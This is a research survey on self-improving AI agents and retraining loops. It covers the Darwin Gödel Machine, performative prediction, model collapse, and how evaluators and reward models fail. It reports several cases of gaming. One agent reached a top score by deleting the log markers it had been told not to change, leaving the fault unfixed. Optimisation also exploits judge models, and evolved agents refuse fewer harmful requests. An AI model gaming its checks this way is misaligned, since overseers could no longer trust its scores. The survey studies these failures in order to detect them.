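| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The reduced versions seem to have been run only once each, so the gap between the two middle rows is weak evidence of a real difference. The near-total loss of progress without an archive is much less likely to be due to chance.

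### What the archive protects against

An archive of earlier agents limits a harmful edit to a single branch, because the system can go back to one of them instead of building every later edit on the harmful one. This automates the precaution from adaptive control of keeping a tested version.

An archive also lets the system tolerate a temporary drop in score. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that always built on its best agent so far would have skipped them.

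However, the archive's rising curve can be misleading because the system never deletes an agent. The best recorded score therefore cannot fall, even if most edits do harm. The archive also does not protect against faults that the evaluator misses.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented a fault in which the model writes out the results of a tool it never used. The scoring program detected the fault by looking for markers in the agent's logs. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two edits by removing the markers, which it had been told not to change, and the fault remained. Another agent reduced the fault but scored only 1.67. The archive kept both agents, with the worse one ranked higher.

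### Does the failure steer the edit?

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a failure to the model that diagnoses what to change, but the system's progress could also come from trying many changes and building on the ones that happened to work. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the system's public logs to test whether showing the model the failure makes a difference.

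When the system bases an edit on a failed task, it picks that task at random from the ones the parent agent failed. If the chosen task influences the edit, the child agent should solve it more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If the edit had nothing to do with the chosen task, the chance that this task is among the 4 is 10%.

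Rong He added up these chances for 145 edits from six runs and calculated that luck alone should have solved about 16.4 of the chosen tasks. The new agents solved 12. They solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the parents' other failures, a difference well within the range of chance. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point advantage, so strong steering is unlikely, but the test could have missed a weak effect.

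The edits also did little good on average. In the full system's SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain from parent to child was 1.1 percentage points, with an estimated standard deviation of 6.4 points across edits after allowing for noise.

Selection can turn such edits into progress. Suppose ten edits to the same agent have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the effects follow a bell curve and the tests measure them exactly, the best of the ten resulting agents will score about ten points higher than their parent. Repeating the process from that agent produces a rising score, even though the edits don't help on average.

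Rong He simulated the SWE-bench runs with edits of this kind. In the simulated full system, the best agent typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Without an archive, the figures were 24% and 23%. The simulation's noise and spread came from the same runs, so it shows only that selection could explain the curves.

The test can also miss useful feedback, because an edit that helps equally with every failure gives the chosen failure no advantage. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes this more likely because it tells o1 to propose a general improvement and never shows the failed task to the agent that writes the code. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines without rewriting the whole file.

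A model can steer its edits toward a particular failure when it is shown that failure directly. In a controlled experiment, Rong He had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revise its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The revised instructions fixed that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the model's other mistakes. But overall accuracy fell by 19 points on average, because the revisions broke far more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. About half of this loss disappeared when the scoring allowed longer answers and other formats.

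Steering seems to help most when one edit can remove the cause of many failures. When Rong He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as one to round results to the nearest ten, the revisions raised accuracy by 5.4 points on average. A second study did not let the model change the answer format and measured accuracy on questions not used in the editing. Eight rounds of editing raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points when they removed a planted rule, but by less than one point when the instructions had no planted fault.

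The Darwin Gödel Machine thus looks closer to random search plus selection than to feedback control. Scores matter mainly when the system picks parents. An edit that is not aimed at an error cannot overshoot it the way the corrections in the toy models did. This kind of search is more likely to fail because a noisy or faulty evaluator scores the wrong agents too highly, or because the system loses its good ancestors.

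### Choosing parents by their descendants, and edits by comparison

Two successors changed how the search works. The Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) adds up the passes and failures of each agent and all its descendants, then picks a parent at random, favouring agents with a high combined success rate. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 12 of 40, while agent B passes 5 of 10 and its descendants pass 22 of 40. The combined rates are 36% for A and 54% for B, so the system would usually build on B, even though A itself scored higher. Selecting agents that are good to build on is closer to the idea of recursive self-improvement than selecting agents with high scores.

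*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that way of choosing parents but changed the evidence behind each edit. An agent may still see one failed attempt. It may also compare two of its own attempts at different tasks, which can separate a general weakness from an accident of one task, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another branch at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the comparison can show what the first one lacked.

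The Huxley and Mendel systems started from the same agent, with the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, Huxley raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and Mendel raised it to 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, Huxley raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and Mendel raised it to 78.3%. Mendel's Polyglot score was 74.6% without comparisons between branches and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks.

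The two systems' Polyglot gains also carried over differently to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that neither had used during its search. The starting agent scored 16.7% there and the Mendel agent 26.7%. The Huxley agent scored 13.3%, despite having gained 27 points on Polyglot.

Because the two systems made the same number of edits, these results suggest that better evidence can produce better edits, and therefore that feedback can steer them. The support is still weak. Liu and colleagues acknowledge running few independent repeats, and a five-point gap on 60 tasks is only three tasks. A test like Rong He's could show whether the comparisons help agents repair the failures they were shown.

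### Plateaus and the question of acceleration

Rong He found no sign of accelerating self-improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run. Edits to stronger agents did not bring larger gains, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

Self-editing did lead to more of the attempts producing a working agent. When agents edited themselves, this share rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When the first agent made every edit, it fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because that agent could no longer handle code that had changed so much. The share can't exceed 100%, so from 43% it can grow by a factor of at most 2.3.

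Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, gave a system more control over its own improvement. A single frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays text-based games and rewrites its scaffolding between rounds. It also rewrites the strategy that guides those rewrites, but the program that carries out the strategy rewrites stays fixed. Zhou ran five rounds on each game.

| Game | Starting scaffolding | After five rounds, strategy fixed | After five rounds, strategy editable |
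|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Crafter | 11.6% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| TextWorld | 40.0% | 46.0% | 65.0% |
| MiniHack | 0.8% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| NLE | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

Letting the model edit its strategy seems to have helped on the first four games, but the two versions did about equally well on three sets of puzzles that Zhou held back from the search. On NLE, the hardest game, the model made so little progress that its scores could barely guide the edits.

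Most of the improvement usually came in the first round. On Crafter, the best version appeared in the fourth round and the fifth was worse. On one set of puzzles, performance on the tasks used for the search rose steadily from 22% to 56%, in steps of about 11 points. The gains showed no sign of compounding, but five rounds are too few to establish a lasting plateau.

None of these runs shows sustained acceleration, but they could easily have missed it because every system kept its weights frozen and most runs ended within 100 rounds. Benchmarks also hide acceleration when scores are near their maximum. A better test would give each generation of agents the same editing job, on new code and with the same budget, and measure whether later generations do it better.

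## Does repeated retraining on a system's own effects and outputs converge?

The agents in the previous section had frozen weights. Retraining creates a slower feedback loop, because a deployed model influences the data used to train its successor. The model may change the world that supplies the data, as when programmers reword their requests to suit a coding assistant. It may also generate the data itself, as when a laboratory trains a model on text from an earlier version. Researchers have proved convergence theorems for both cases, but language models only partly meet their assumptions.

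### When the model changes the world it learns from

When a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call predictions like this *performative* because they influence what they predict. They asked whether the usual response, repeatedly retraining on the new data and deploying the result, converges. Their condition for convergence uses three numbers, whose letters are unrelated to those in the stability budget.

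| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ε | The furthest the data can move when the model's weights move by one unit |
| Smoothness, β | The most that training's push on the weights can change when a data point moves by one unit |
| Strong convexity, γ | The least by which the push towards the best weights grows with each unit of distance from them |

Strong convexity means that the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, is shaped like a bowl with no flat bottom. If εβ/γ is below 1, the theorem guarantees exactly one *stable point*, meaning a fixed point of retraining. It also guarantees that

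distance from the stable point after n retrainings ≤ (εβ/γ)^n × starting distance

To see why, take two versions of the model whose weights are a distance D apart. Their data differ by at most εD, so at any given weights the gradients of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεD. At the weights that are best for the second dataset, the second gradient is zero, so the first has size at most βεD. By strong convexity, the size of the first gradient is also at least γ times the distance from those weights to the weights that are best for the first dataset. The two retrained models are therefore at most (εβ/γ) × D apart. Retraining leaves the stable point unchanged, so if εβ/γ is less than 1, it moves any other version closer to that point.

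So εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is 0.8, at most about 11% of the initial distance remains after ten retrainings, compared with 0.1% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.95. At 1 or above, convergence is no longer guaranteed, although a particular loop may still settle because all three numbers describe worst cases. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that some problems converge no faster than this formula allows, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

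A navigation app that predicts how likely a back road is to be clear can illustrate one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples. Drivers jam the road when the prediction is 50% or more and leave it clear when the prediction is lower. Retraining on the latest traffic therefore makes the prediction alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Near 50%, a tiny change in the prediction can switch the road from clear to jammed, so the drivers' response has no finite sensitivity.

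Neural networks violate the convexity assumption. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, gives different weights but identical predictions, so the loss has many equally low points instead of one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore assumes that the loss is convex in the predictions instead of the weights, which is true of most common loss functions. It still assumes that each retraining finds the best available predictions, which training a large network does not guarantee.

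The basic theory also leaves out memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Programmers who have spent a year adapting to an assistant will not react to a new model that way.

### Stable is not the same as best

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the forecast to show that the stable model need not have the lowest error. With one choice of numbers, on tosses that favour heads, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. A model that forecasts 83% raises the actual chance of heads to 77%. Its forecast is slightly too high, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

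A model can lower its error by making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. An overseer might reasonably prefer the stable model to the one with the lowest error, since the latter may have achieved its low error through steering. The two models are close together when the data's sensitivity to the model is low relative to the convexity of the loss. They also compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model.

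### Older data, penalties and noise

A pipeline can also retrain on data from several past versions. In a framework that assumes convexity in the predictions, Khorsandi and colleagues proved that averaging the data from the last two versions raises the limit on the gain from 1 to about 1.155. Averaging does not change the stable points.

An example with a single number suggests when averaging helps. Suppose a deviation comes back 1.1 times as large with the opposite sign, as when drivers avoid a recommended road. Retraining on only the latest data then makes the swings grow by 10% a round, while averaging the last two rounds shrinks them by about 26% a round. If the deviation comes back with the same sign, averaging only slows the growth, from 10% to about 7% a round. Khorsandi and colleagues' framework confines predictions to a bounded set, so this self-reinforcing loop can converge in their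 sense by reaching the edge of that set.

Self-reinforcing loops are the subject of Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In his example, a platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch for longer, which makes people watch them for longer. The model's next prediction for a video is

next prediction = (q + B × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

where q is the part of watch time that comes from the video's own quality, B is the strength of the feedback and δ is a penalty that training places on large predictions. The gain is B / (1 + δ). With B = 1.5 and no penalty, deviations grow by 50% a round. With δ = 1 the gain falls to 0.75 and the predictions settle, so a strong enough penalty can stabilise even a strong feedback loop.

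The settled predictions are proportional to quality if the feedback is equally strong for every video, but they can be misleading if it varies. With δ = 1, two equally good videos with B = 0.5 and B = 1.5 settle at q/1.5 and q/0.5, so the second scores three times as high only because promotion helps it more.

In this model, two successive retrainings are enough to measure the gain. If the first moves the predictions by 10 units and the second by 6, the gain is 0.6. The calculation requires plenty of data and a constant environment, because a change in q or B between rounds would distort the ratio. Still, a company could try it with records it already keeps.

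In practice, each round of retraining uses a limited sample, and the sampling errors carry over into later rounds. With a gain of 0.8 and the same amount of sampling noise each round, the variance of the settled model is 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8 times that of a single round. Error bars based on the latest round alone would therefore be 40% too narrow. Gao, Wen and colleagues derived the general version of this calculation in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026). They tested it on simulated data, on a model of an educational programme, and on a language-model router that chooses which responses to sample and then learns from them. Conventional confidence regions could miss the stable point far more often than their stated error rate.

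### When the model writes the data

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train, generation after generation, on their predecessors' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues documented it in 2024. Rare material disappears first (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, if a phrase occurs in one text out of 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts by the last one, there is a 37% chance that none of those texts contains the phrase. A model that learns only from them then has no way to recover it.

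*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to samples from its previous fit narrows, on average, towards a single point. Larger samples slow the narrowing. For a single variable, the average spread halves in about 25 generations with 10 samples per generation, and in about 275 with 100. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik and colleagues, 2024) finds that a simple statistical model of language always collapses if it trains only on synthetic data.

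These theorems describe a gradual decline, but some experiments with language models produced repeated phrases within ten generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one rapid form of collapse to the random numbers that software uses to pick each word. A starting value called a seed determines these numbers. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, requests in a batch that share a seed get the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in the next generation.

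Liu and Han trained a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on 2,100 of its own samples for three generations. When all requests used the same seed in every generation, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15%. When the shared seed changed each generation, the proportion ended at about 95%, and when each request had its own seed, it stayed above 99%. Seven models from five families lost their variety with the repeated seed and kept it with separate seeds.

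Training makes the sampled words more likely, and repeating the seed then favours the same words again in the next generation. Switching to separate seeds after three generations still left the favourite phrase in 46% of samples.

Without the repeated seed, slower problems remained. Five of the eight models that Liu and Han studied drifted gradually. The other three became incoherent within three generations while their variety scores stayed high, so an overseer who watched only that score would have missed the failure. The models had 1 to 4 billion parameters, and most conditions had a single run, so these rates may not carry over to larger systems.

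### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that in linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each synthetic batch replaces the last. The error stays below a fixed limit if the pipeline keeps the real data and all earlier synthetic batches.

The reason is easiest to see in a model that estimates a single average. Suppose each batch adds an independent sampling error with variance 1. If each new batch replaces the old data, the errors add up to a variance of 10 after ten batches. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the pool, so it shifts the estimate by 1/n of its error and adds 1/n² to the variance. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) describes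 the same limit for linear regression, where the error stays within π²/6 times that of a model fitted to real data alone.

Accumulation averages out independent errors, but a consistent bias still builds up. If each synthetic batch is off by an extra amount b in the same direction, the estimate shifts by b × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …). This shift has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, reaching about 1.9b after ten batches and 4.2b after 100.

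Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. More complicated models can do worse, and Barzilai and Shamir constructed artificial cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) find in *Strong Model Collapse* that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data approaches zero, which seems to contradict the hopeful results. Much of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean worse performance than real data alone would give, which can happen even when the error stays bounded.

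Bertrand and colleagues studied a pipeline that keeps one fixed set of real data and adds newly generated data each round. Let r be the number of synthetic items per real item. If the type of model can match the real data perfectly, their theorem guarantees convergence when r is below 1/2, and each round multiplies the distance from the best model by at most r / (1 − r). With one synthetic item for every four real ones, at most a third of the distance remains after each round. The guarantee requires a smaller r if the type of model fits the data less well.

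The guarantee applies only to a model that starts close enough to the best one, and it assumes unlimited samples. A second theorem shows that with finite samples, the model stays near the best one with high probability. The limit on r can be stricter than necessary. In the single-average example, the exact multiplier is r / (1 + r), the synthetic share of the data, so any mixture with some real data would converge.

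Experiments with image generators are consistent with this. Every model that trained only on its own images deteriorated. A model trained on small everyday images stayed stable with as many synthetic images as real ones, while a model trained on faces was stable only with fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones. The stable models didn't need new real data in any round, although a model trained on a fixed dataset would presumably keep reflecting the world as it was when the data was collected.

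### How much fresh data is enough?

A toy model shows what fresh data can do about a repeated bias. Suppose each round of training adds a bias b, such as a slight preference for longer answers, and a share f of the training data is fresh and free of accumulated bias. Then

next bias = (1 − f) × (bias now) + b

The bias settles when the amount that the fresh data remove, f times the bias, equals b. That happens at b/f.

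| Fresh share f | Bias settles at | Rounds to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2b | 1 |
| 10% | 10b | 7 |
| 1% | 100b | 69 |
| 0% | Never settles | n/a |

A short trial can't show whether the bias will eventually level off or grow without limit. Starting from zero, the bias after ten rounds is 10b with no fresh data and 9.6b with 1% fresh data. Experiments with language models typically run for only a few generations, so they are weak evidence of where the loop ends up.

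### Filtered data and self-written lessons

Most pipelines filter what they generate, for example by keeping only programs that pass their tests. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example before the model retrains, in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They proved that, in linear regression, a suitable retraining process converges to the verifier's central estimate if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the process converge faster, but to the same estimate.

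Early rounds of retraining can improve the model even if the verifier is somewhat biased, because filtering removes random errors faster than it introduces systematic ones. Later the verifier's bias dominates, and the gains stop or reverse. A rising score in the first few rounds is therefore poor evidence about the final result.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds, keeping the most realistic 10% of its output each time. The best resulting model scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real digits. Without the filter, quality fell sharply. The verifier that selected the images had itself learned from up to 60,000 real images, so the filter added information that the generator's training set lacked.

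In a similar test, a language model with 135 million parameters summarised news articles, and a verifier chose the summaries closest to human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a version without the verifier fluctuated around its starting score. Because the verifier compared summaries with human-written ones, it again brought in real data.

A model can also write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage, writes out its implications and finetunes on them. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kind of implications that led to the most correct answers.

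| Training material for Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers after learning one passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's notes after two rounds of reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Further rounds brought diminishing returns. When the model learned a series of passages in sequence, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined. A loop's performance on the measured task can thus level off while the model continues to change in other ways. Every update began with a new human-written passage, and the reward came from questions with known answers, so the experiment does not test for collapse.

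*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) goes further by having the model write a program that changes its weights directly, without the usual training algorithm. The edited model then writes the next edit. The method uses separate data to screen, accept and finally test the edits, which reduces the risk that they only improve scores on the tests used to select them.

In *self-play*, the model sets the problems as well as solving them, so the loop may receive no outside tasks. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes such systems as fragile, with many levelling off or collapsing after a few rounds, and argues that a fixed dataset, or none, limits what they can learn. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which systems collapsed by default if they failed to control what entered training or to ground their rewards in reality. *When Updating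 Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that the rule for admitting generated tasks affects stability more than the reward design does.

Self-play can also cycle. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes problem-setters that produce varied questions within each batch but return to the same types in later rounds. Checking each batch separately would not detect this cycling, so the system has to compare new questions with earlier ones.

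### Which result fits which pipeline

| Pipeline | Closest result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that retrains on its users' behaviour, such as Cursor's | The performative prediction theorem of Perdomo and colleagues | Users remember earlier versions, and the network is not convex |
| Training on web text that includes older models' output | The accumulation result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues | The proof covers linear models and does not limit a repeated bias |
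| Finetuning on a fixed real dataset plus new synthetic data | The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues | The model must start near the best one, and the tests used images |
| Retraining on output that passes a test or a judge | The verifier theorem of Yi and colleagues | The proof covers linear regression |
| Finetuning on notes about new documents | The experiments of Zweiger and colleagues | No convergence theorem, and earlier knowledge fades |
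| Self-play without outside tasks | Experiments that often plateau or collapse | The outcome depends on the admission rule and the reward |

Cursor's frequent updates probably resemble small training steps more than complete retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a loop that takes a single step on each new batch of data converges, but only under a stricter limit on sensitivity than complete retraining requires.

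Many pipelines combine both kinds of influence, which weakens the protection that fresh data give. If users have adapted to a model, their new data already contain part of its bias. If that part is a fraction s, the settled bias in the toy model rises from b/f to b / (f × (1 − s)). With 10% fresh data and s = 0.8, the settled bias is 50b instead of 10b. If s reaches 1, the bias grows without limit, however much new data the pipeline collects. To know how much protection its fresh data provide, an operator would need some data from people or tasks that the model has not influenced.

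## What can go wrong unseen when the evaluator is part of the loop?

Fresh data help a retraining loop because they contain information the loop did not produce. The evaluator's scores also need to be independent of the loop. The evaluator is the loop's sensor, so the loop cannot correct an error that the evaluator does not detect.

### A score that hides a swap

Suppose an agent's score has two parts. One is its true quality. The other is exploitable error, meaning the points it gains from the evaluator's weaknesses, such as a judge model's taste for long answers:

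score = true quality + exploitable error

An agent with 70 points of quality and 10 points of evaluator error in its favor scores 80. If ten rounds of edits leave it with 55 points of quality and 25 of error, it still scores 80. Scoring it a thousand times would reduce the noise in that figure but would not show how much of it is quality and how much is error.

Engineers can sometimes work out a hidden quantity from how a measurement changes. For example, if a score were the sum of a constant quality and an exploitable error that halved each round, a drop from 80 to 75 would mean the error had fallen from 10 to 5. In a self-modifying pipeline, both quality and error usually persist until an edit changes them, so engineers can't separate the two just by watching the score over time.

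A second measurement does, provided the error affects it differently. If the second measurement picks up a fraction c of the error, then

exploitable error = (first score − second score) / (1 − c)

Expert reviewers who are not swayed by length have c = 0. If they rate the agent at 55, the gap of 25 points is the error. At c = 1, both measurements have the same weakness, and the gap is zero however large the error is. At c = 0.9, the formula multiplies any noise in the gap by ten. For two judge models, c may well be close to 1. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that judge models agree with people about 80% of the time but favour long answers and their own output.

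Optimisation amplifies the evaluator's errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as pushing a model into the evaluator's "null space", the set of changes that don't affect the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds that an optimiser tends to satisfy the signal instead of the goal if it can learn the signal and the signal is easier to satisfy than the goal. For example, if a point of real quality takes ten edits and a point of flattery takes one, a search that scores the two equally will mostly find flattery.

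### Settling firmly on the wrong value

The refusal loop from the toy models shows the effect of a biased sensor. Suppose the pipeline's target refusal rate is 2%, but its evaluator misses half of all refusals because it does not count polite deflections. The pipeline edits the prompt until the measured rate is 2%, when the true rate is 4%. Within the stability limits, a stronger correction may bring the true rate to 4% sooner, but it will still settle there. If new users push the true rate up to 8%, the loop brings it back to 4%. An overseer who tested the loop by disturbing it would see it recover quickly and might conclude that it was working correctly.

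*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. With one variable, a loop that updates z to a·z + b settles at b / (1 − a) if a lies between −1 and 1. That condition does not depend on the true value, and a biased sensor shifts the resting point by changing a or b.

Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, looked for a similar gap between stability and correctness in language models' answers. If confident mistakes were fragile, small disturbances would expose them. Okutomi added slight random noise to the models' internal representation of yes-or-no factual questions, 40 times per question, and measured how far later internal states moved. They moved only 2.2% more for confidently wrong answers than for confidently right ones in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.1% more in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.4% more in Qwen2.5 7B. The DeepSeek result was too uncertain to rule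 out a difference above 10%.

A prompt that asked for self-criticism made the internal states steadier overall but did not selectively repair wrong answers. The experiment tested only single answers and one kind of disturbance, so it does not show a self-modifying loop at a false fixed point, but it is a reason not to treat an answer's steadiness as evidence that the answer is right.

### When the reward model retrains too

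In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to earn a high predicted reward. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effects of imperfect predictions by using a large "gold" model in place of people and comparing the predicted reward with the gold model's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, in this set-up, the predicted reward almost always rises, while the gold score rises for a time and then often falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

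A common remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds, running most designs eight times. Their language model had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold model's score narrowed from round to round, but gains faded after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained in every design.

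The most reliable design kept the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the language model from its original version each time. Some runs instead continued from the previous round's model and used only a sample of the comparisons. These runs overoptimised again in the second round, and the better evaluator did not undo what the model had learned from the worse one. They never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds.

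In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can also entrench a mistake. The language model's answers become the reward model's next training data, but standard training ignores this influence. They derive the missing term in the training gradient, assuming the reward model always has a single best fit. This term lowers the value of answers the reward model currently overrates. In a simulation with a known ideal answer, standard training approached the ideal and then drifted away, while training with the extra term reached it. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences.

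The test on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, gives weaker support. A judge model compared the corrected and standard models' answers to 817 questions. When the correction used the simulated true preferences during training, the judge preferred the corrected model 440 times and the standard one 256 times. When the correction term was instead estimated from changes in the reward model, the judge preferred the corrected model 242 times and the standard one 201 times, with 374 ties. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from extra measurements.

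The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model was trained on only the 50 latest samples, whereas Wolf and colleagues' best design kept all samples. A reward model that is no longer trained on old comparisons can again misscore answers it had learned to score correctly.

### When the model grades itself

Some pipelines have no outside evaluator. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it. Average accuracy on three separate competition tests peaked at about double its starting value, although the training used no answer key. On a training set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward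 the model gave itself jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

Under this reward, a model can earn a perfect score by giving the same answer to every problem, because all 32 attempts then agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model at training step 846. In a chemistry problem, the model correctly calculated the mass of sugar as 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also calculated the correct speed for a turning wheel and again answered 0. Both attempts earned full reward.

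Voting is amplifying feedback because it strengthens whatever the model already prefers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, voting drives the probability of the model's favourite answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This doesn't explain why different problems end up with the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that a change that moves all answers in the same direction is rewarded on every problem, while a change specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem. Its experiments support this explanation, since collapse grew with the size of the training set and removing the shared direction prevented it. In a neural network, however, the instability then moved to another shared direction.

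The explanation fits two other results. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when they trained on only 30 problems, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small datasets prevent collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of the large training set, with correct answers, was enough to identify a good point to stop training. That is about 174 problems, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of up to four percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline. Using majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model as labels also kept training stable, with similar accuracy, because the model being trained could no longer influence its own labels.

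Self-grading does not always fail, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions under which such training works as unsettled. It examines whether errors in the votes used for grading have a shared component across a batch of problems. Unrelated errors should largely cancel out, but a shared error pushes the model in the same direction at every step.

### When safety is not in the score

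A loop can also raise its score while a quality the score doesn't measure gets worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) named this *misevolution* and tested agents before and after they changed their memory, workflow, tools or weights. Several teams have since made similar comparisons. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families through 500 steps of self-evolution, and *SEABench* (2026) compared evolved and unevolved agents on 3,435 attempts each.

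| Study and change | What it measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: lessons from three rounds of coding, kept in memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues: 20 rounds of workflow search | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*: 500 steps | Harmful requests refused | 96–99% | 70–75% |
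| *SEABench*: evolution of several components | Attempts with a safety failure | 24% | 32% |

The cause was clear in the workflow search. The winning workflow made three attempts and picked the best, which helps with ordinary programming, but when given a harmful request, it tended to pick the most complete harmful program. The memory result is harder to interpret because an agent with no memories also has a shorter prompt, so part of the drop may come from the added length rather than the memories' content.

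Usefulness often rose along with harm. In *SEABench*, evolved agents completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and evolving component. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that save reusable skills and found that evolution raised usefulness in 15 of 21 settings and harm on malicious tasks in 17. A pipeline that ranked its versions by usefulness alone would have promoted many of the more harmful ones.

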